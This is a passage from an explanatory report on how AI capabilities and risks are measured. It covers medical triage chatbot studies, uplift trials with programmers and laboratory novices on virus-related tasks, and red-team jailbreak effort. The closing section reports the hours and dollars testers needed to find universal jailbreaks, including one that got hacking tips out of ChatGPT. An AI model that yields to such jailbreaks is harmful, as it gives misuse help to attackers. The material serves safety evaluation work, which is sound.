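These scores mostly reflect how often a model sends people to a doctor unnecessarily. A program that always answered "non-emergency care" would have scored 67%, because that was the right answer for 30 of the 45 cases. Only two cases were emergencies, too few to show whether newer models miss fewer of them.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau et al., 2026) compared an older and a newer model from each of four families. The newer model's overall accuracy was 25 points higher for Gemini Pro and 7 points higher for Grok, but 3 points lower for GPT-5 and 5 points lower for Claude Sonnet.

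The age of the models is therefore not enough reason to dismiss Bean's result. But neither of these comparisons involved users, and a newer model might be better at detecting that someone has left out an important symptom even if it is no better at classifying a complete case. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but thought it unclear whether people using them would do any better.

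### Thirty-three responses out of 64

The other study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, is the source of the finding that OpenAI's tool rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, an error known as under-triage. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, wrote 60 vignettes, which are short descriptions of a patient. They ran each in 16 variants, changing the patient's race and gender, whether the message included a remark that could bias the judgement (such as someone playing down the symptoms), and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as having no insurance. ChatGPT Health had to answer each of the 960 messages with one of four letters:

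- **A:** monitor the problem at home.
- **B:** see a doctor in the next few weeks.
- **C:** see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.
- **D:** go to the emergency room now.

The 51.6% figure comes from only 64 of the 960 responses. For half the vignettes, the doctors who set the answers accepted either of two neighbouring letters. Only four of the rest had D as the right answer. Two described an asthma attack and two diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Each illness had one version with measurements, such as laboratory results, and one without. Each of the four vignettes had 16 variants, giving 64 responses, and 33 of these were not urgent enough.

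| Emergency | Responses that were not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta (added later) | 0 of 128 |

The 64 responses are far from independent, because variants of the same vignette tended to get the same answer. The correlation between responses to the same vignette is roughly 0.6, based on the first four rows of the table. The 64 responses are therefore equivalent to about six independent ones, by the earlier formula for repeated versions of a request. A reviewer made a similar point about the whole study in the journal's peer review file, writing that "the model isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations don't affect its answers.

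The same reviewer had earlier questioned how few emergencies there were. The researchers then added the four textbook emergencies in the last row, and ChatGPT Health got all of them right. They ran these more than two weeks after the main test, so OpenAI may have updated the model in between. Across all the emergencies, the tool under-triaged 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither 52% nor 17% estimates how often it misses emergencies in real use, because that depends on which emergencies people bring to it.

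The errors themselves are still worrying. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health often noted the warning signs but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Missing information cannot explain its error in the ketoacidosis case, where it recognised the condition from the laboratory results but in some variants still recommended a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. The researchers point out that even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency.

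Weilnhammer and colleagues found similar reasoning in psychiatric cases, though much less often. The 15 chatbots they tested under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. In those cases, the chatbots often recognised a severe decline but chose a less urgent option because the person lacked a classic sign such as active suicidal intent.

OpenAI's tool also has a banner that directs people at risk of suicide to a crisis line. For a patient who described suicidal thoughts and a method, the banner appeared in all 16 variants without measurements and in none of the 16 with them. In another scenario, it appeared more often with measurements, in all 16 variants compared with 7 without. The prompt format was otherwise the same in both versions, so format alone cannot explain why the banner appeared in some variants and not others.

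### OpenAI's reply and the researchers' answer

OpenAI objected that the study was unlike real use, mainly because it didn't allow a conversation. According to Digital Health Insights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026), the company said that it designed the tool for exchanges of several turns, in which users add context by answering follow-up questions. The Mount Sinai prompt prevented this by instructing the model to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

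The researchers answered that their vignettes were complete and clearly written, so the tool was unlikely to do better with the incomplete messages real patients send. They therefore thought their error rates were probably a lower bound.

This answer overlooks the other differences between the test and ordinary use. A patient's first message may be less informative than a doctor's vignette, but a chatbot that can ask for a blood sugar reading may still get the information it needs. The study's results also do not support the idea that complete information produces the fewest missed emergencies. Measurements improved accuracy overall, but ChatGPT Health under-triaged 56% of the emergencies that included them and 47% of those that did not. That difference is based on only four vignettes, so it may not mean much.

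The reviewer had raised the objection before publication, saying that the prompts were unrepresentative of real patients and suggesting that the researchers let the model answer freely. The researchers replied that they had tried no other wording, and they added to the paper's limitations that the model had been forced to choose a letter.

OpenAI's reply is also incomplete. OpenAI identified a plausible flaw in the test, but its statements reported by Healthcare Brew and Digital Health Insights contain no figures showing that ChatGPT Health catches more emergencies over several turns. They therefore don't establish how much the flaw affected the result.

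### Rerunning the cases in other formats

Fraile Navarro and colleagues set out to measure the effect of the format. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region, so they used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Their first experiment seemed to support OpenAI. They wrote 17 scenarios with the help of language models and gave them to five models in two forms. One form copied the restrictions of the Mount Sinai prompt, and the other was a message like one a patient might send, with no instructions about how to answer. Average accuracy was 63.6% with the restrictions and 70.1% without them, a gain of 6.4 points when calculated from the unrounded averages.

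One asthma case produced a much larger effect. The researchers changed only whether the models had to choose a letter or could answer in their own words. Each model answered 25 times in each format.

| Model | Recommended emergency care by letter | Recommended emergency care in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
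| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Anyone who saw only the letters would have concluded that three of these models could not recognise a dangerous asthma attack. The title of an early version of the paper by Fraile Navarro and colleagues attributed triage failures to the test format rather than the models' ability, and the paper argued that the models triage better when the interaction is natural.

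But the first experiment used new scenarios and changed several things at once. Some of the patient-style messages left out measurements, for example, and the messages came without the general instructions that accompanied the restricted prompts. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore ran a stricter experiment on the 60 original vignettes, with six models. They rewrote each vignette as a patient's message without adding or removing any facts. A doctor then checked the rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or made the problem sound more or less urgent. They varied the wording and the form of the answer separately:

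| Wording | Form of the answer | Correct on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter (the exact Mount Sinai prompt) | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's message | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

This time, the most natural format, a patient's message with a free-text answer, scored lowest, about 3 points below the exact Mount Sinai prompt. The best results came from a patient's message followed by an instruction to answer with a single letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew the general claim that natural interaction fixes poor triage performance. They also changed the paper's title to describe the format as one influence on the result, alongside the model's ability.

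Anyone who alleges underelicitation is predicting that a particular change to the test will raise the score. Here the prediction was that models would triage better if they could read and write ordinary prose. This was true for the researchers' own scenarios but not for the original ones. The first experiment alone would have made the objection look far stronger than it was.

A model could still give the right answer to the exact prompt. In a separate check, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 variants of the original symptoms-only asthma vignette, while ChatGPT Health had done so in only one. GPT-5.2 is therefore a positive control for that vignette. The prompt may still have lowered ChatGPT Health's score, just as requiring a letter answer had lowered GPT-5.2's in the researchers' own asthma case.

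That check also shows a weakness in the stricter experiment, which used only one of the 16 variants of each vignette. With the exact prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care for the symptoms-only ketoacidosis vignette in all 8 variants without a biasing remark, but in only 1 of the 8 variants with one. Omitting such variants may have made the models look safer than a full replication would have. For the variant that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used, the fair comparison with their 17% is ChatGPT Health's one miss in four, not 51.6%.

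The researchers also tried adding an instruction to reason like a frontline clinician and to consider separately how serious a condition is and how soon someone needs to see the patient. With the patient's messages, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0%, compared with 74.2% in free text. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 80.8% to 66.7%. Both Claude models did slightly better with extended reasoning switched off. The researchers ran each set-up only once, so small differences may be due to chance. Still, a critic can't assume that a more careful prompt or more reasoning would have helped ChatGPT Health.

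### Turning prose into a grade

Part of the poor result for free text came from the scoring. A letter can be scored directly, but a paragraph of advice first has to be matched to a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had two language models do the matching, instructing them to grade the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if things changed.

For the symptoms-only ketoacidosis vignette, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones (the acids that build up in this condition), to see someone that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The graders usually recorded this as C, a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. The scale has no letter for a same-day visit and cannot record advice that depends on a test result. When the researchers sent the same message but asked for a letter,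 the models chose D every time.

On the four emergencies, every free-text answer that the graders marked as too low received a C, and none told the patient to wait for weeks or stay at home. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the free-text answers made going to the emergency department depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient at least one direct question. The test ended after the model's first reply, so the graders had to score that reply as final advice.

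Scoring may not have caused the whole difference, because the researchers collected new answers in each format instead of grading the same answers in two ways. A model may actually give more urgent advice when it has to choose between C and D than when it answers in prose. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask each model for advice in prose, then ask it to translate that advice into a letter.

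The answer key is another possible source of error. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the free-text answers, without seeing the grades, judged 20 of 23 to be safe. The doctor also said what advice would have been appropriate for 15 difficult answers, and this matched the answer key in only 6 cases. The doctor disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency room. The models did badly on the symptoms-only version of that vignette in every format, but more elicitation could not show whether they share a dangerous weakness or the key is too strict.

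However, one doctor's opinion of a sample chosen for its difficulty is weak evidence against the answer key. The three doctors who wrote the key had guidelines to refer to and agreed almost perfectly. Agreement can be much lower in other areas. When Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 50 clinicians to rate the urgency of the study's psychiatric cases, two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time.

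### Chatbots that interview the patient

Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important experiment still missing is a test with several turns. They propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that the model can ask questions without another model playing the patient. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) takes a step toward such a test with four cases written by doctors. Each opens with an incomplete, misspelled message that makes the problem sound harmless, and the danger emerges over later turns.

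The best evidence on follow-up questions comes from a much larger study in which people described symptoms they actually had. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to one of five chatbots between June 2025 and April 2026. One chatbot, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, let the user lead the conversation. The other four used different methods to draw out more information, from a fixed list of medical questions to an interview that the model directed itself.

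The researchers could check the results for 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider. They counted a chatbot as right if that diagnosis was among its five suggestions. The four interviewing chatbots were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead. A fixed list of questions and an interview directed by the model worked about equally well. For 517 of the conversations, the chatbots' suggestions were more accurate than those of doctors who read the same transcripts.

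This finding supports OpenAI's view that follow-up questions matter, but user-led conversation, which Breda and colleagues describe as the default in most consumer products, gave the worst results. The finding also weakens the complaint that Bean's participants were unskilled, because a developer can make up for poor prompting by having the model ask better questions. If a company has not built that into its product, a test of the product should count the resulting errors.

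SymptomAI addresses only the first of the two problems in Bean's transcripts. It measured whether the right diagnosis appeared in the chatbot's list, but not whether the user recognised it or went to the right place for care. In Bean's study, users of GPT-4o often left the right condition out of their answers even though the chatbot had named it. SymptomAI also had no group without a chatbot and relied on people to report their own diagnoses.

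Google has also tested a chatbot in a clinic. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one under the safety rules they had set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. With only 98 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3%. The trial took place at one hospital and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off with the chatbot.

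None of these studies uses a current model to repeat Bean's comparison. A repeat would randomly assign people to a 2026 chatbot, the same chatbot with a built-in interview, or a control group using their usual sources, and record where they decided to seek care. If people with the ordinary chatbot now did better than the control group, Bean's result would be out of date. If only the interviewing version helped, that would suggest the usual chat window fails to elicit abilities the models have, and that developers should add an interview.

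## Trials of people using AI in software and laboratory work

An uplift trial compares people with and without AI help on the same task, as Bean's team did with health chatbots. In one trial, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI, which looks like evidence of AI failure. In another, AI did not noticeably help laboratory novices complete tasks involved in building a virus, which looks like evidence of safety. Both results are open to the objection that the participants may not have known how to get good work out of the AI.

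### Developers who worked more slowly with AI

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran the programmers' trial for METR. They recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. The trial had four steps:

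1. Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and split up any that would take more than about two hours.
2. The developer predicted how long each job would take with AI and without it.
3. The researchers flipped a simulated coin for each job. Depending on the result, the developer could use any AI tool, or none, or had to work without generative AI.
4. The developer did the job, usually while recording the screen, and reported the time it took, including any corrections that a reviewer asked for.

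Earlier trials had found that AI increased the lines of code or the number of changes that programmers submitted. Both can rise without programmers getting more done, for example if AI writes wordier code. METR avoided this problem by having the developers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it.

The developers completed 246 tasks and took 19% longer when they could use AI. The 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) was 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and even after the trial they believed it had saved them 20%.

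Most of the developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They accepted fewer than 44% of the code changes it generated and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. They seemed to lose the most time on tasks they already knew well, where they had less to learn from the AI.

Becker and colleagues expected people to overgeneralise from this result, so they listed claims it does not support. One is that AI fails to speed up most developers. Most developers, unlike those in the trial, do not work on huge projects they have known for years. Another unsupported claim is that nobody could use the same AI systems more effectively on the same work.

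### Whether the developers lacked practice

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Willison suspected in a blog post that the trial mainly measured a learning curve, with developers slowing down while they worked out how to fit AI into their habits. The one developer who Becker and colleagues believed had more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor worked faster with AI.

METR had given the developers live training and checked that they could use the main features. Its data also count against a short learning curve:

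- Developers who had used Cursor before the trial slowed down about as much as those who had not.
- Leaving out each developer's first eight jobs with AI made little difference.
- Developers did not clearly improve over their first 50 hours with the tool.

After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. This developer had been slower with AI, and adding their jobs to the over-50-hours group reduces the group's estimated speedup from about 25% to about zero.

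A commenter on *On METR's AI Coding RCT*, who had consulted METR, said that 14 of the 16 developers rated themselves average or better at using Cursor by the end. But the same developers mistakenly thought AI had made them faster, so their self-ratings are weak evidence. The commenter also noted that developers could always choose not to use AI, so someone who knew exactly when it would help should not have been slower on average. This suggests that these developers used AI on tasks they would have finished faster without it.

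The trial is strong evidence that a few more days of practice would not have reversed the result. But two developers are too few to show what hundreds of hours would do.

METR was more open to the objection that the tool may have limited the models. Cursor normally generated only a few thousand tokens at a time. A set-up that made many attempts in parallel and had another model choose the best might have been more reliable, though METR has no evidence of how much this would have helped. Preliminary tests also suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet agents working unaided could often write the core of a solution for some of these projects, though they tended to leave out documentation and tests. The trial is good evidence of how the tools of early 2025 affected these developers' work, but much weaker evidence of the most the models could have contributed.

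### The 2026 follow-up

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, including agents that carry out whole tasks by themselves. METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| Developers | Change in time when they could use AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
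| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include zero. Based on conversations with participants, METR still thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. METR also thinks the new figures probably understate the speedup, because the second experiment likely missed the people and tasks that gained the most.

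The design requires developers who are willing to give up AI on half their tasks, and by late 2025 many were not. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI group. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

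The first trial also had some selection of tasks. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they had not submitted tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. They also thought that citing the result three months later would be a mistake because the tools were improving so quickly.

The data from METR's second experiment gave an overall speedup of about 6%, though METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, tried to estimate what the experiment had missed. It arrived at about 20% using assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, and its author did not offer that figure as a best guess.

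Surveys do not settle how much AI speeds people up. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast. The developers in the first trial thought they needed 20% less time with AI when they needed 19% more, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents overestimated by the same factor, AI still doubled their speed, but nobody knows whether they did. METR's staff, who know about the overestimate in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work.

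As AI tools improve, fewer enthusiasts will agree to work without them, so this design becomes less able to detect a speedup as the speedup grows. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same assigned job.

### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI and biology, ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have access to the internet only.

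The participants came to a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together represent making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals, equipment and materials, but no instructions beyond safety training. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The people who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

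The researchers had decided in advance that the main measure would be how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to finish as people without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants can swing the result. If two more people with AI had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

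Hong and colleagues planned their trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. So few people succeeded that, by their later calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%.

Those percentages are detection rates, so they can go into the formula for weighing a null result. Suppose the trial had a 5% chance of a false positive, and a reader thinks AI is equally likely to double a novice's odds of success or have no effect. A non-significant result lowers the probability of a doubling only from 50% to about 40%. With the same 50% starting probability, it would lower the probability of a tripling to about 22%. In drug-trial terms, the experiment had little assay sensitivity for modest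 help. A third group with a human tutor would have provided a positive control.

The same numbers are strong evidence against much higher success rates. Four successes in 77 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. If 27% of novices with AI could complete the core tasks under these conditions, about 21 of the 77 should have done so, and only four successes would be extremely unlikely.

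Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

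AI helped most clearly with growing cells, the first of the core tasks. With AI, 68.8% of people succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was slightly larger and statistically significant.

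People with AI also got further through the tasks they did not finish. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate for 21 of them was higher in the group with AI than in the group without it. These 21 results depend on one another, because the same people did all the steps and had to complete the earlier ones to reach the later ones. A separate analysis that accounted for the order of the steps estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress.

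AI probably gave novices modest help, and a very large effect under these conditions is unlikely. The headline result does not show that AI gave them no help.

### How forecasters updated

While the trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict its result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the predictions with the actual result. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

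| | Success with internet only | Success with AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. The typical forecaster also expected AI to slightly more than double a novice's chance of success. The trial did not refute that ratio, which lies within its confidence interval, but it did refute the prediction that 27% of people with AI would finish.

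Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

A small change was reasonable, because laboratory skill is only part of what an attacker needs and the trial left open whether AI gives modest help. The forecasters said their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat with newer models found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They did not expect such a result soon, and predicted that 7% of people would succeed with AI in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial.

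### Whether the novices lacked practice

All the novices had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers divided them into groups. The training covered prompting, uploading documents and images, and dealing with false answers, but used no examples from the study. Afterwards, people in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Some barely used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify why an experiment was going wrong.

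Hong and colleagues checked whether people who used the models more did better at growing cells. They found no clear relationship with either the amount of text or the number of images. Heavier text use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the interval was wide, from 0.71 to 2.73. Participants also chose how much to use the models, so those who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a real benefit.

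Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading a description, in which case better prompts would not have closed much of the gap.

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, warned in a post for METR that such trials may understate what models can do in the real world. The trials measure a model's abilities and its users' skill together, and many people are slow to learn how to use AI well. Other companies may also need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Righetti's warning was tentative, since nobody yet knows whether these trials underestimate or overestimate real effects. Unlike an attacker, Active Site's novices could not study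 the subject outside their sessions, but they also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

Lack of practice is a better objection to a safety claim based on this trial than to METR's result for programmers. A software company deciding whether to buy an AI tool needs to know how its staff will do with it, including those who use it badly. But a developer who says that a model cannot help novices make a virus has to consider unusually persistent novices, who may practise for much longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues accept this and say that their result may not be an appropriate estimate of the worst case.

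### Four times as accurate on a computer

A study by Scale AI, which tests AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got a very different result with models from the same period. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The experts had worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

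The large ratio partly reflects how rarely people succeeded without AI. According to the critique *Novice Uplift?*, accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so novices with AI still got roughly five problems out of six wrong. That 12-percentage-point gain is close to the 13.5-point gain in the success rate for growing cells at Active Site. Since 55% of Active Site's internet group succeeded at that task, AI could not have made success more than 1.8 times as likely.

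The two studies do differ on the core tasks as a whole. A fourfold improvement would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 27%, and Active Site's data make an effect that large very unlikely.

The kind of task explains at least part of this. A written test gives the novice a precise question in technical language, which they can paste into a chat window. In a laboratory, the novice first has to notice that something is wrong and describe it, then carry out the advice by hand. Zhang and colleagues' participants may also have been better at using AI, since some had experience testing language models or writing prompts.

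Their study also has weaknesses. Only 57 people took part, and 10 of them did the work on six of the eight problem sets, alternating between working with and without AI. A few participants found some of the questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on one set early.

Even on these written problems, models working alone often did better than novices using them. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that users were not getting the models' best work. A safety test based only on the novices' scores would have missed some of what the models could do, but the models' scores alone would have led to an overestimate of what these novices could get from them.

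### Wrong advice or weak use

Some people took Active Site's result as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that comes only from practice. In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND, a research organisation, published an analysis of what the participants had asked the models and done with the answers. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined one of the core tasks, in which participants had to choose materials from a list and pick a method before they began any hands-on work. They studied this planning step because people could do it entirely on a computer, and AI should have been especially useful there.

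Active Site recorded that 60 people in the AI group requested materials and that 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, so Rodriguez and colleagues used the participants' notebooks to find out what each person had used in their last attempt.

| What happened to the 77 people with AI | Number |
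|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong materials | 27 |
| Used the right materials with the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed in the laboratory | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 48 did not succeed, and 31 of those had a plan that could not have worked. Among the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% by Active Site's original count. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned well may also have been better at the manual work.

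Some of the bad plans came from the models. Both research teams found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice on this task. If a participant followed such advice correctly and failed, the cause was not a lack of tacit knowledge. It was also not underelicitation if the model would have given an expert the same incorrect advice.

Other bad plans probably resulted from poor prompts. Rodriguez and colleagues chose this step because they expected models to get it right given enough context, and the models of mid-2025 were much less reliable when people prompted them poorly. The 31 bad plans therefore include both model errors and user errors, and the counts do not show how many of each. Researchers could separate them by giving the same 2025 models a well-written version of each participant's question. A correct answer would suggest that the participant's prompt caused the original error,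 and a wrong answer would suggest that the model did.

The 17 people who failed with a workable plan are also hard to classify, because they may have lacked manual skill or followed bad advice at a later step. The notebook counts cover only the AI group, so they cannot show whether people using the internet without AI planned any better. The counts may therefore help explain why so many people with AI failed, but not why they did no better than people without it.

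Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models, from 2026, no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and gave much better answers to poor prompts. They suggest that a new trial could find more uplift. The improvement with poor prompts matters particularly for safety, because developers can't rely on novices being bad at using AI if a model gives useful answers to bad questions. But nobody has yet shown in a repeat of the trial that better advice leads more novices to succeed.

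Such a repeat would also soon be out of date. Righetti counted four launches of leading models during the eight weeks of the original trial, which cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Righetti proposes running trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each new model. Some models would then be on sale for months before anyone tested them with novices, so Righetti limits the proposal to models whose safeguards the developer can still tighten after release, which excludes models that anyone can download.

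## Red teaming and the complaint of too much elicitation

Red-team exercises measure what determined experts get out of a model, whereas uplift trials measure what ordinary people do. The testers may try to extract dangerous information that the model should refuse to give, or look for situations in which it does harm without being asked. Critics can object that testers who find nothing didn't try hard enough, while defenders of the model can object that testers who find something alarming tried too hard and built a situation in which nobody would ever use the model.

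### What a clean result leaves out

A report that "the red team found no way past the safeguards" could describe two people working for an afternoon or a hundred working for a year. Suppose a model has a weakness that a team would take 20 hours to find on average, with the same chance of finding it in each hour of searching. A five-hour search would miss it 78% of the time, and a 60-hour search would miss it 5% of the time.

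Readers also need to know how many testers there were, how skilled they were, how much they spent, what access they had and why they stopped. A clean result is much weaker evidence of safety if the team ran out of time while it was still making progress than if it ran out of ideas.

The UK's AISI often reports its effort as the time its testers need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. According to the UK government, this time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly 40-fold improvement. AISI found some way around the safeguards of every system it tested, so a pass-or-fail result would have hidden the improvement. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the same red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

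These times depend on the testers as well as the safeguards. A team that has improved its tools may break an equally good safeguard faster the following year, and any single time is partly luck. The times also vary by subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of AISI's red team describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A developer could truthfully report strong results on biology for a model that is easy to jailbreak on other subjects.

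The research organisation FAR.AI measures attackers' effort in dollars. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, it found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models it tested, and estimated that an attacker using the same approach would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one, if one exists. At the other end of the leaderboard, the figure was $58. FAR.AI cautioned that finding no jailbreak is "not a certificate of safety", because its figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. A dollar figure helps readers judge which attackers would be deterred, since a cost of $14,000 would put off a casual troublemaker but not a well-funded criminal group.

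Access can matter more than time or money. When AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave it versions of the model with some guardrails removed, prototypes of unreleased safeguards, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections so that AISI could test the others separately. If testers with this much help find nothing, outsiders probably won't find much either, but outsiders might need far longer to find any flaw that these testers do find.

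A headcount is harder to interpret. In a public red-teaming challenge that Gray Swan ran with AISI, 161 of the thousands of participants won prizes from a pool of $171,800, but some participants may have tried for months and others for minutes. Sarti, Pal and colleagues (2026) reported both a number and a period for their study of AI agents, in which twenty researchers tried to break the systems over two weeks. An exercise of this size can be enough to show a weakness because, according to their project page, *Agents of Chaos*, it often takes only one concrete counterexample. If the twenty researchers had found nothing in two weeks, that would have been much less convincing evidence that the systems had no weaknesses.

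### Eight test suites

Developers also test safeguards with fixed lists of harmful requests. Kaur audited eight such lists to see whether they contain enough prompts to support the claims people base on them. Kaur used the number of prompts in each list but assumed the harm rates, because few developers publish measured rates.

A model passes a suite if it gives no harmful replies. The table shows how many independent prompts a suite needs for a model with a given harm rate to have less than a 5% chance of passing.

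| Harm rate | Prompts needed | Suites that are large enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 7 of 8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | None (the largest has 2,100) |
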